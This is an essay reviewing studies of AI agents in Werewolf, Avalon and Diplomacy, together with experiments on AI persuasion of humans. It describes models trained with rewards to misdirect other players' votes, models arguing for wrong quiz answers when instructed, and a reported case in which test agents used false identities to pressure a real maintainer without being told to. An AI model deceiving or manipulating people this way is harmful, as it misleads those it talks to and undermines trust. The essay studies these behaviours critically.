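Future agents may be better liars because researchers can train them to influence other players. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding small models only for winning did not reliably teach them to play. A win depends on too many other things, including other players' mistakes, for a model to learn which of its choices helped. The models improved more when the researchers rewarded them for guessing roles correctly or for influencing other players' votes.

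In the researchers' largest test, a trained model played all the villagers in nine-player Werewolf, and each of nine other models took a turn as the werewolves. The trained model won 72 to 96 of its 100 games against each opponent. No people played, but evaluators rated finished games from 1 to 5. The average rating for overall quality rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after it, while the rating for humanlike play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00. The evaluators saw everyone's roles and the villagers' private reasoning, so the players could not deceive them. The researchers say they invited people to do the rating, but they also checked for overlap between their "scalable evaluator" and one of the opposing models, Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that a language model did some of it.

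A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to training a model to lie. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. It chose an innocent player to blame and earned a reward when the others voted for that player and spared the werewolf. During training, the share of votes that missed the werewolf rose by 36.5 per cent for DeepSeek-7B and by 12.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only about 3 per cent for three other models. All the voters were language models that the researchers had not retrained, so the Minion may have learned to exploit habits that people don't share.

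## Do AI players sway human players more than people do?

In two studies that counted how often players changed people's minds, AI players did so less often than human players. One study used a debating game with agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the other used Diplomacy with CICERO, so both results concern programs from 2022 and 2023. Newer agents have won games with people and earned good ratings from them, but a player can do both without changing anyone's mind.

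### Persuasion without lies, and lies without persuasion

In the seven-player Werewolf game described earlier, Ruth deceived the villagers without persuading any of them. She hid her role, left the arguing to Owen and voted with him. Priya, a villager, tried to persuade the others by saying what she really thought. If she had won over Nadia and Karim, she would have changed two votes without deceiving anyone, and the group would have voted Owen out by four votes to two.

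An AI player can be good at avoiding suspicion and bad at persuasion, or the reverse, so a low rate of suspicion against an AI werewolf is weak evidence that it can change votes. GRAIL, the Avalon agent built by Rahimirad and colleagues, is a useful test of persuasion alone because it plays only for Good. Its prompts instruct the language model to argue confidently for a party when its belief in the party is strong and to admit doubt otherwise. They also instruct it to write like a college student, so GRAIL hides that it is a machine even though it shares its suspicions openly.

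An honest agent can still mislead people by mistake. In games without human players, Rahimirad and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the agents' messages against the game record. It flagged false claims in 9 per cent of GRAIL's messages when the agent ran on the largest Llama 3.1 model, and in 25 per cent with the smallest. In one message in the paper, the agent objects to a player by wrongly claiming that she was in the party when the last quest failed. Such a message could change a vote, but it isn't deception in the sense used here, because the program isn't designed to create the false belief.

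### How GRAIL works out who is Evil

GRAIL's estimates come from a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities to the rules and evidence that bear on them. Each of the six players has a role variable *r*, which is 1 for Evil and 0 for Good. One factor enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil:

*f*(*r*₁, …, *r*₆) = 1 if *r*₁ + … + *r*₆ = 2, and 0 otherwise

This factor rules out every combination of roles with the wrong number of Evil players. For each player, another factor gives the probability that the player is Evil, which a small neural network estimates from the parties, votes and quest results so far. Rahimirad and colleagues trained the network on about 104,000 online games without their chat, and later found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough.

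The program then passes numbers back and forth between the factors and the players until its estimates settle. For each player, it compares the most probable set of roles in which that player is Evil with the most probable set in which the player is Good.

The earlier five-player example, in which two separate parties fail, shows why the rule about numbers matters. In the paper, Alice and Bob form the first party, Carol and Dave form the second, and Eve is in neither. Each Evil player makes a quest fail 70 per cent of the time. There are ten possible Evil pairs. The first failure rules out the three pairs that include neither Alice nor Bob, and the second rules out the three that include neither Carol nor Dave. The four remaining pairs each have one member from each party, so Eve is certainly Good. Each of these pairs would produce two failures with the same probability, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,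 so Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave are each Evil with probability 0.5.

In the paper, the language model assigns each of the five players a 0.5 probability of being Evil. That is correct for four of them, but the probabilities add up to 2.5 when they should add up to 2, because only two players are Evil.

The language prior is the starting probability that GRAIL takes from the chat. It is 0.5 + β for a player who has come to look more suspicious, 0.5 − β for one who has come to look less suspicious, and 0.5 for the rest.

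Suppose β is 0.1, the chat makes Alice look guilty and Bob innocent, and exactly one of them is Evil. If Alice is Evil, Bob must be Good, and that case has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The reverse case has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Alice's probability of being Evil rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Eve's stays at zero whatever anyone writes about her, so a liar can shift the probabilities GRAIL assigns only among players whom the quest results have not cleared.

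The best value of β depends on how accurately the language model judges players. In the researchers' tests with the smallest Llama model, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76, because the model often suspected the wrong players. With the largest Llama model, accuracy hardly changed.

### Fifteen games with GRAIL

Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL with 44 students in 15 sessions of two games each. In each session, two people played Evil and one played Good alongside three Good agents. The same people played one game with GRAIL agents and the other with agents that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. The researchers varied which came first. In one session, a fourth agent replaced an absent participant.

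The researchers tried to hide the agents from the students by running two sessions at once in the same computer lab, so that each student could see five others who might have been in the game. The program also split the agents' messages into sentences and delayed them by five to seven seconds. Some students still noticed that they were playing with machines.

Good won ten of 15 games with GRAIL (67 per cent) and four of 15 with o4-mini (27 per cent). The reported *p*-value for the difference is 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with only 15 games, Good's true win rate with GRAIL could be anywhere from about 42 to 85 per cent. GRAIL is still probably the better agent. Its votes also distinguished parties with an Evil member from those without one better than the human players' votes did (*p* = 0.007).

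GRAIL could have achieved all of this without persuading anyone. A party needs four of six votes. Three agents that see the same quest results and vote by the same rule will usually vote alike, so together they can block any party and need only one more vote to approve one. The human Good player wants the same parties to succeed and will often supply that vote without being persuaded. The o4-mini agents also had three votes, so the difference between them and GRAIL must come from how well each judged the other players or from the messages each sent.

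Games without people suggest that GRAIL gains little from talking to its teammates. Rahimirad and colleagues teamed it with ReCon, an agent that prompts a language model to consider the game from other players' perspectives. A Good team of four ReCon agents won 20 per cent of its games. The win rate was 23 per cent with one GRAIL agent on the team, 43 per cent with two, 65 per cent with three and 68 per cent with four. If GRAIL could persuade its teammates, the first GRAIL agent should have raised the win rate by much more than three percentage points. But each figure comes from at most 40 games, and people may respond to arguments that ReCon agents ignore.

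### What the students thought of it

After each game, the students rated the Good players from 1 to 5 for contribution and for how helpful their comments were. They rated GRAIL higher than the o4-mini agents on both. They rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than the human Good player's (*p* = 0.035), but did not rate its contribution significantly higher (*p* = 0.105).

Evil players gave the human Good player's comments an average rating of 3.57 and GRAIL's 3.88. Only Evil players rated the human, because there was no other person on the Good team. They know who is on which side, so they may be good judges of what helps Good, but GRAIL was not trying to convince them. It was trying to convince the human Good players, who gave its comments 3.69 and the o4-mini agents' 3.40, a small difference with only 14 raters.

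The agents' advantage over people is also less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.035 suggests. If the Evil players' two sets of ratings were independent, the published averages and standard errors would give a *p*-value of about 0.10. The reported value could still be right if the researchers compared each student's rating of the agents with the same student's rating of the person, but they do not specify which kind of *t*-test they used. Either way, a rating of helpfulness does not show that a comment changed a vote.

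Rahimirad and colleagues write that GRAIL often fails to convey its reasoning persuasively. When several copies played together, their messages became repetitive, which made them easy for people to recognise. A teammate who reads similar messages from three players has good reason to question all three.

### The first agent to defeat people?

In their abstract, Rahimirad and colleagues call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. Good teams with GRAIL agents in three of the four seats won 67 per cent of their games against human novices. But the paper and its appendix describe no games with people in every seat, so four human novices on the Good team might have won just as often. The only controlled comparison is with o4-mini.

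DeepRole outperformed people at Avalon in 2019, though it used no language. CICERO does use language, and it beat people in a study with recruited players a year before GRAIL. GRAIL's claim to be first therefore holds, at most, for games with hidden roles.

The human players were at least harder for GRAIL to read than AI opponents. Its estimates of who was Evil became confident late in games against AI teams but stayed less certain against people. Using the chat also made a bigger difference with people. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than AI agents, but warn that the prompts for Good and Evil agents differed too much for a direct comparison. The neural network was trained on human games, so unfamiliarity with human play probably doesn't explain the difference, though novices may vote less predictably than regular players on an Avalon website.

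### Four changes of mind

Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion more directly in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*. Their game has no hidden teams. Six players each pick a vegan, vegetarian, pescatarian or omnivorous diet as the best compromise between nutrition and concern for the climate. They spend an hour in private one-to-one text chats, and after each chat both players can change their choice. A player earns one point for changing someone's mind and three for ending the game with the most popular opinion, and the top two receive double pay.

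The researchers ran ten games between people, ten between agents, and 17 with three people and three agents. The 97 students who took an active part learned only afterwards whether they had played with agents. The table covers all the chats that players completed.

| Who could change their mind | Chat partner | Type of game | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | All people | 32 of 250 | 13% |
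| Person | Person | Mixed | 7 of 45 | 16% |
| Person | Agent | Mixed | 4 of 134 | 3% |
| Agent | Person | Mixed | 43 of 134 | 32% |
| Agent | Agent | Mixed | 38 of 148 | 26% |
| Agent | Agent | All agents | 114 of 572 | 20% |

People in the mixed games changed their minds after about one in six chats with another person, but after only one in 33 with an agent. Flamino and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between players and games. They estimated that the odds of a change were about six times lower with an agent, with a plausible range from about two to 25 times lower. The range is wide because people changed their minds only four times after talking to an agent, but a twofold reduction would still be a clear disadvantage.

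The students also found the agents less convincing than the people. When they named the most convincing player in a mixed game, they chose people 24 times and agents 18 times (43 per cent agents). For the least believable player, they chose people 11 times and agents 31 times (74 per cent agents). Random choices would have gone to agents at least 60 per cent of the time, because each student could choose from three agents and at most two other people.

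Agents still earned more points than people, but their lead probably didn't come from persuasion. In the mixed games, chats with people led to 50 changes of mind, and chats with agents led to 42. Agents changed their own opinions readily, which makes it easier to end up with the majority. Their total may also include points from the games in which agents talked only to each other.

Some of the agents' weakness came from the program rather than the models. The program gave each agent a limited number of messages, and some chats ended abruptly when an agent ran out. Agents greeted people mid-conversation, replied to themselves, or wrote messages that were too long and formal. In chats during the mixed games, 14 of the students identified an agent, and people who suspect they are talking to a bot may not take its views on diet seriously. Agents with a better program or a newer model might have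 changed more minds.

### CICERO and the value of talk

In Diplomacy, seven players command European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. An army often needs a neighbour's support to take a territory, so players depend on allies who may betray them. The AI player CICERO first plans its moves, then uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan.

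Meta entered CICERO in an online league in 2022. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. They say this could be due to its negotiating or its choice of moves, and designed two experiments to find out.

Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play 180 games against one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The researchers counted supply centres, the territories that decide who wins. Messages about moves were the most useful type, adding about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that includes zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of the same program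 may be able to anticipate each other without talking, which people cannot do, so messages could matter more in games with people. Having a silent CICERO play against people would test this.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games with people in the second experiment, which we mentioned earlier. The wins are slightly less impressive because copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had an equal chance of winning, CICERO would have won about 14 games. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about one time in 100, so CICERO was the stronger player. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

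CICERO was much worse than human players at changing people's plans. When a person suggested a move that another person had not planned, the second person adopted it 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent when CICERO made the suggestion. This is good evidence that CICERO won mainly through its moves, and that a program can beat people at a negotiation game while being about half as persuasive.

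CICERO's attempts to persuade human players succeeded half as often as people's did, but it made more of them. It had more seats and sent about twice as many messages from each one as a human player did. Both CICERO and people tried to persuade with around 8 per cent of their messages, which would mean that CICERO changed a human player's move roughly 60 times, while people changed one another's roughly 40 times.

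Distrust may have held CICERO back. The human players knew that a bot was taking part and became good at recognising it. They took 14.4 per cent of its messages for lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from people, even though CICERO appears to have been more reliable. It broke its commitments to people in 0.76 per cent of messages, while people broke theirs to one another in 1.5 per cent. These rates are rough, because about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were false alarms.

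People also lied more to CICERO than to each other. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lower rates, 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, because they divide by all the messages that people sent. People caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

### Agents that all talk alike

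Several agents can influence people just by agreeing with each other. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, players paired up at random, wrote a description, and then saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. The share of agents ranged from none to three-quarters, so the study includes an all-human control.

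When one player in eight was an agent, the agents seemed to move towards the people's wording more than the people moved towards the agents', although with only three agents the difference could be chance. When at least a third of the players were agents, people moved towards the agents' wording significantly more than the agents moved towards theirs. People in mostly human groups tended to describe the shape as a thing, such as a sitting rabbit, while descriptions in groups that were three-quarters agents were mostly lists of triangles and squares.

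The agents could sway people without good arguments because they all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so they described the shape in similar ways from the beginning and changed their descriptions less than people did. People at first resisted wording from partners they took for AI, but adopted it as it became the norm. When Chen and colleagues told agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less.

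Players in this game had no reason to lie or to distrust a partner, and their goal was to match each other. Werewolf players have much more reason to resist being swayed. Still, a villager who hears three players separately accuse the same person will probably take that more seriously than one accusation. If the three are copies of the same model, they may all have made the same mistake.

An AI without a vote can influence a group too. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed in groups how to divide money between charities. AI facilitators shifted some of the allocations without bringing the groups closer to agreement, but people still preferred having a facilitator. Such influence can help a group, as in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), where groups had to choose the best candidate when no member began with all the facts. In half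 of the groups with a facilitator for the whole group, at least two members ended up knowing all of the best candidate's outstanding qualities, a larger share than in the other conditions.

### Training an agent to persuade

Agents can also learn to choose words for their effect on other players. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, describe a program that does this in Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Before the agent speaks, a language model drafts a message and lists three replies it would like from the next player and three it would not. A second, smaller model rewrites the draft. During training, it earned a reward based on how its version changed the probability of each reply, as estimated by a third model:

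reward = sum of log P(wanted replies) − sum of log P(unwanted replies)

A rewrite that doubles the probability of each wanted reply and halves that of each unwanted one raises the reward by 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2. Rewarding only the wanted replies also improved the agent's results against other agents, but penalising only the unwanted ones made almost no difference. The messages grew longer with training, which could be a handicap in a chat where people write four-word messages.

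The researchers then had 16 volunteers play five games of Werewolf each, always with six agents. The best agent with rewritten messages won 44.1 per cent of its games, compared with 41.3 per cent for the same agent without rewriting and 40.0 per cent for the volunteers. People cast an average of 0.39 votes per game against the agent with rewriting and 0.54 against the one without. These differences are small for 80 games, but a simpler agent also won more often with rewriting, in 28.8 per cent of games compared with 20.7 per cent without it.

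Zhang and colleagues trained the agent to persuade, but their tests with people mostly measured how well it avoided suspicion. A message can keep votes away from the speaker without moving them to anyone in particular. The training reward is also an indirect measure of persuasion, because it depends on what the next player is likely to say, and people playing Werewolf may vote differently from what they say.

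A persuasive manner may even be a disadvantage. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* used a questionnaire to score models on whether they tend to assert their own view or accommodate others. When the models played Werewolf with each other, the more assertive ones won 40 to 51 per cent of the time and the more accommodating ones 54 to 57 per cent. Werewolf teams won 45 per cent of games in the two line-ups with accommodating werewolves and 10 per cent in the two with assertive ones. An assertive werewolf draws attention to itself, while an accommodating one can go along with a mistake the villagers are already making, as Ruth did.

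The same researchers ran 20 games with one person and seven models. They reported wins and survival but not whether the models changed the person's mind. Asking the person the before-and-after questions that Yang and colleagues put to language models could have shown this.

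## What the games show about AI manipulation of people

An AI that wins at Werewolf by lying might seem likely to mislead people elsewhere too. Spelled out, this argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To win a social deduction game, a player has to deceive or sway people in conversation.
2. AI players do this at least as well as human players.
3. The skill carries over to settings that are not games.
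4. Models will use it, either unprompted or because a user tells them to.
5. People therefore face manipulation that they cannot resist.

Games provide evidence mainly about the first two premises. The other two need evidence from outside games, and there is now a good deal of it for the third.

### Winning without changing anyone's mind

The first premise is only partly true. DeepRole beat people at Avalon without sending a message, and CICERO won most of its Diplomacy games although it was less persuasive than the people it played.

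A quiet werewolf like Ruth can also win just by avoiding attention, so wins are weak evidence about manipulation. A manipulator outside a game usually wants something specific, such as money, a vote or a password, and has to change what somebody does to get it.

How well a model passes for a person is also a poor guide to how well it persuades. The larger of the two Mafia agents went undetected, yet it won only about as often as the human players. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that about three in four people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, but it was still at least as persuasive as a human opponent. A fraudster's chatbot may need to pass for human to start a conversation, but it must also persuade the victim.

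### What a poor result can mean

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In the largest test with people, an AI werewolf did as well as a human one. In *Secret Robot*, evil teams with AI members did worse than human teams. Kao's evidence that AI players lie better comes from a language-model judge.

Poor results may understate what the models can do. The agent may have had a weak prompt, and prompts can make a large difference. In the Turing test, a persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The agent may also have run on a small or old model, as many of the game agents did. Or the model may have been reluctant to lie, since developers commonly train chatbots to be honest. An agent that plays a werewolf half-heartedly would lose just as often as one that lies badly. Researchers could test for reluctance by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that all the players have agreed to be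 lied to. If the agent then won more often, reluctance probably caused some of its earlier losses.

A bad score therefore doesn't show the most a model can do. It doesn't support the second premise either, and anyone who blames every defeat on the prompt could never discover that AI players were worse than people. A fairer test would let skilled engineers improve the agent on practice games, then freeze its prompt before the scored games.

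### Why a game may be harder or easier than ordinary life

Players of social deduction games expect lies, compare each other's stories, and lose if they trust the wrong person. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger has usually had no warning. Deceiving people may therefore be harder in these games than in ordinary life, and an AI that only matches people at Werewolf might do better against someone who isn't looking for a liar.

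In other ways, games make lying easier. Villagers have almost no facts and must vote soon after the discussion, so they often act on weak clues. Someone who gets a request for money from a stranger can search the web, ask a friend or wait a day. They also have more reason to check, because they could lose their savings rather than just a game.

Over several months, a manipulator could build trust and learn what its target worries about, but it would also have to keep its story consistent. Personal knowledge about the target is more clearly an advantage than time, and an agent gets very little of it when players use code names. The games can't show the combined effect of these differences, so the third premise needs tests of persuasion outside games.

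### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which an AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

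The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the top tenth of the 1,154 people who entered a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters voted on which proposals to use and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

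The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far newer than those in most of the games. The table shows how many points each human group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift by people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
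| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's leads have margins of error of about 1.5 points either way. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and no one's exceeded the AI's average. Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier chats had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

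In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is not in serious doubt.

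### Why the AI was ahead

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0 (±1.7). People rated this version as more human but were less persuaded by it, which is further evidence that seeming human and being persuasive are different skills.

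The restrictions also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation is weaker evidence than the slowdown, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. The slowdown changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

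Some of the AI's lead may come from the chat program. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders, and the AI's lead seems to depend on speed. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better than these debaters.

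The AI in the 2026 experiments on opinions also had a more thoroughly tested prompt than most of the game agents. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had tested ways of making a model more persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. The best strategy was to supply plenty of information, and the 2026 experiments used it.

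### Persuading people of something false

Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, so out-arguing a debater is not necessarily manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was supposed to inform people, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence has used their judgement well. But people could hardly tell when the evidence was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

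In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception directly. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. For each question, the program randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

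| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose that answer, with Claude | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The second row overstates the deception, because people who took the quiz alone already got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points and human persuaders by about eight, so Claude was almost twice as effective at misleading people.

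Quiz takers accepted Claude's answers more readily than a human persuader's, whether Claude argued for the right answer or the wrong one. They were almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with Claude as with a human. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with a human persuader, counting a right choice on good advice as a hit and a wrong choice on bad advice as a false alarm.

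Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first experiment. The model was no better than the humans at steering people towards right answers, but it was better at steering them towards wrong ones (34.7 per cent against 28.2 per cent). This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage came partly from words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely". Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their newer models but found that the AI used fewer such words than people did. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation that the amount of information matters. Yet in Liu and colleagues' analysis, word count was no longer significant once they accounted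 for the other features of the messages.

### What personal details add

Salvi and colleagues tested whether a persuader does better when it knows something about the other person. They had 900 people in the United States debate in writing for ten minutes, either with one another or with GPT-4. Some opponents saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

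GPT-4 with these details raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81 per cent, compared with a human opponent who had no details. Salvi and colleagues also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time, which follows from the ratio of the odds:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

The 64 per cent figure leaves out comparisons in which GPT-4 and a human opponent were equally persuasive, so it is not the share of people GPT-4 won over. The average difference was only 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Without personal details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person (22 per cent higher odds, which could be due to chance).

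The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. In September 2026, the researchers withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected *p*-value for the difference is 0.07, and Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *Author Correction* that they cannot conclusively establish that the details gave GPT-4 an extra advantage. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also describes mixed results, with some experiments showing a benefit from personalised messages and others showing none.

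GPT-4 wrote less than the human debaters in these experiments because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. Its tie with people in the debates without personal details therefore fits what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI.

### Ahead in a private chat, behind in Avalon

Together, the three sets of experiments support a limited form of the third premise. AI can persuade people better than other people can, at least in short text chats with strangers. But this may not be the same skill as winning social deduction games, where AI players have mostly matched people or done worse.

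In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words to one person in a typical conversation, while the Mafia agent running on Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 35 words per game to a whole group. If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, a game that rewards short messages takes away most of its advantage.

In a private chat, the person being persuaded hears only one side unless they argue back. In Avalon, if Jonas falsely accuses Hana, she can deny it at once, and three other players can compare their stories. A listener who finds an argument convincing may also hear a friend reject it.

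When a model argues about immigration or charities, it can cite many facts that most listeners can't check during a chat. An Evil player in Avalon, by contrast, has to explain votes and quests that everybody has just seen. Each new lie also has to fit all the earlier ones, because one contradiction can undo an hour of good arguments.

Unlike a persuader in a private chat, who works alone, an Evil player depends on a partner. Poor coordination probably explains why mixed human and AI pairs did so badly in *Secret Robot*.

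These differences do not fully explain the gap between the games and the newer experiments. In Flamino and colleagues' game about diets, agents talked to one person at a time and had no secret role, yet they changed people's minds far less often than other people did. Those agents ran on models from 2023 with a clumsy chat program, so better models and prompts may explain at least some of the gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes much of the disagreement between persuasion studies to differences in context.

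None of these researchers tested the same model in both private chats and a hidden-role game. Two experiments could show which differences matter. Researchers could add a human opponent to Hackenburg and colleagues' chats who could dispute the AI's claims, or they could let an Avalon agent write long private messages to each player. If the AI lost its lead in the chats, or the Avalon agent began to win more, the format would explain much of the gap.

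The results may not carry over to other subjects either. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* says that experiments on political persuasion show AI can shift people's judgement, but cautions against assuming the effect would be as large for health decisions. The same caution applies to fraud, where the victim could lose much more than a £1 bonus.

### Ability and inclination

Lying is part of Werewolf. A werewolf who claims to be a villager breaks no rule and betrays no trust, because everyone agreed to play on those terms. Nobody would call a person dishonest for bluffing at poker. Similarly, a model that lies as a werewolf shows that it can lie, but not that it would lie to a customer or a patient. The fourth premise therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

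When a user tells a model to manipulate people, the model's ability to do so matters more than its inclination, provided it obeys. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both argued for wrong answers when Liu and colleagues instructed them to, despite their safety training. But as in a game, the quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful. A model might refuse to deceive someone who hadn't been warned.

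Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Some of this may be honest campaigning, but an operator with worse aims could copy the method.

Evidence that models deceive people unprompted is much scarcer. The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes test agents that used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, although nobody had told them to deceive. The maintainer refused. AISI is unsure whether the agents believed it was all part of the test. This case shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

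Games could help measure models' inclination to deceive if the rules banned one kind of lie. Suppose players in a Mafia game may lie about their roles but have promised to tell the truth if somebody asks whether they are human. An agent that denied being an AI would be breaking a promise to improve its chances. Researchers could count how often different models did this and compare it with how often human players broke a similar promise.

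### How well people resist

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Human persuaders also deceive people, and most people can resist them some of the time. If AI is somewhat more persuasive than an expert, people will give in more often but won't be helpless.

In the quiz, people still rejected Claude's wrong answers more than half the time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. That is a large effect for a 14-minute chat, but about half of those who talked to the AI still did not support the proposal.

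People can also learn to distrust a particular AI. On the first question of the quiz, compliance with Claude was about 13 percentage points higher than with human persuaders, but the lead shrank by about one point with each question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had firmly rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they later complied 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. With human persuaders, such a rejection made almost no difference. Those who rejected the wrong answers may have been more sceptical or better informed from the start, so this isn't proof that they learned from the experience.

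This kind of learning depends on finding out that the AI was wrong. Quiz takers often knew the right answer, and Avalon players see whether a quest fails. But someone who has read 37 claims about housing policy may never find out which were false.

The effects also weaken with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, five to ten months after their chats, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI no longer had a detectable effect on donations. A single chat is therefore unlikely to change someone's opinions permanently, but a temporary change could still matter if the chat comes just before an election or a bank transfer. The experiments also did not test what happens when an AI talks to the same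 person every week.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument, and one that doesn't depend on whether AI can win at Werewolf. In private text chats, a well-prompted AI can shift opinions more than human experts do, and an AI told to mislead people can do so more often than a paid human amateur. An operator could also run thousands of these chats at once, which no team of canvassers could match.

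### What telling people can do

People who know they are talking to an AI can at least decide how far to trust it. In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is reasonably obvious, according to another firm, DAC Beachcroft.

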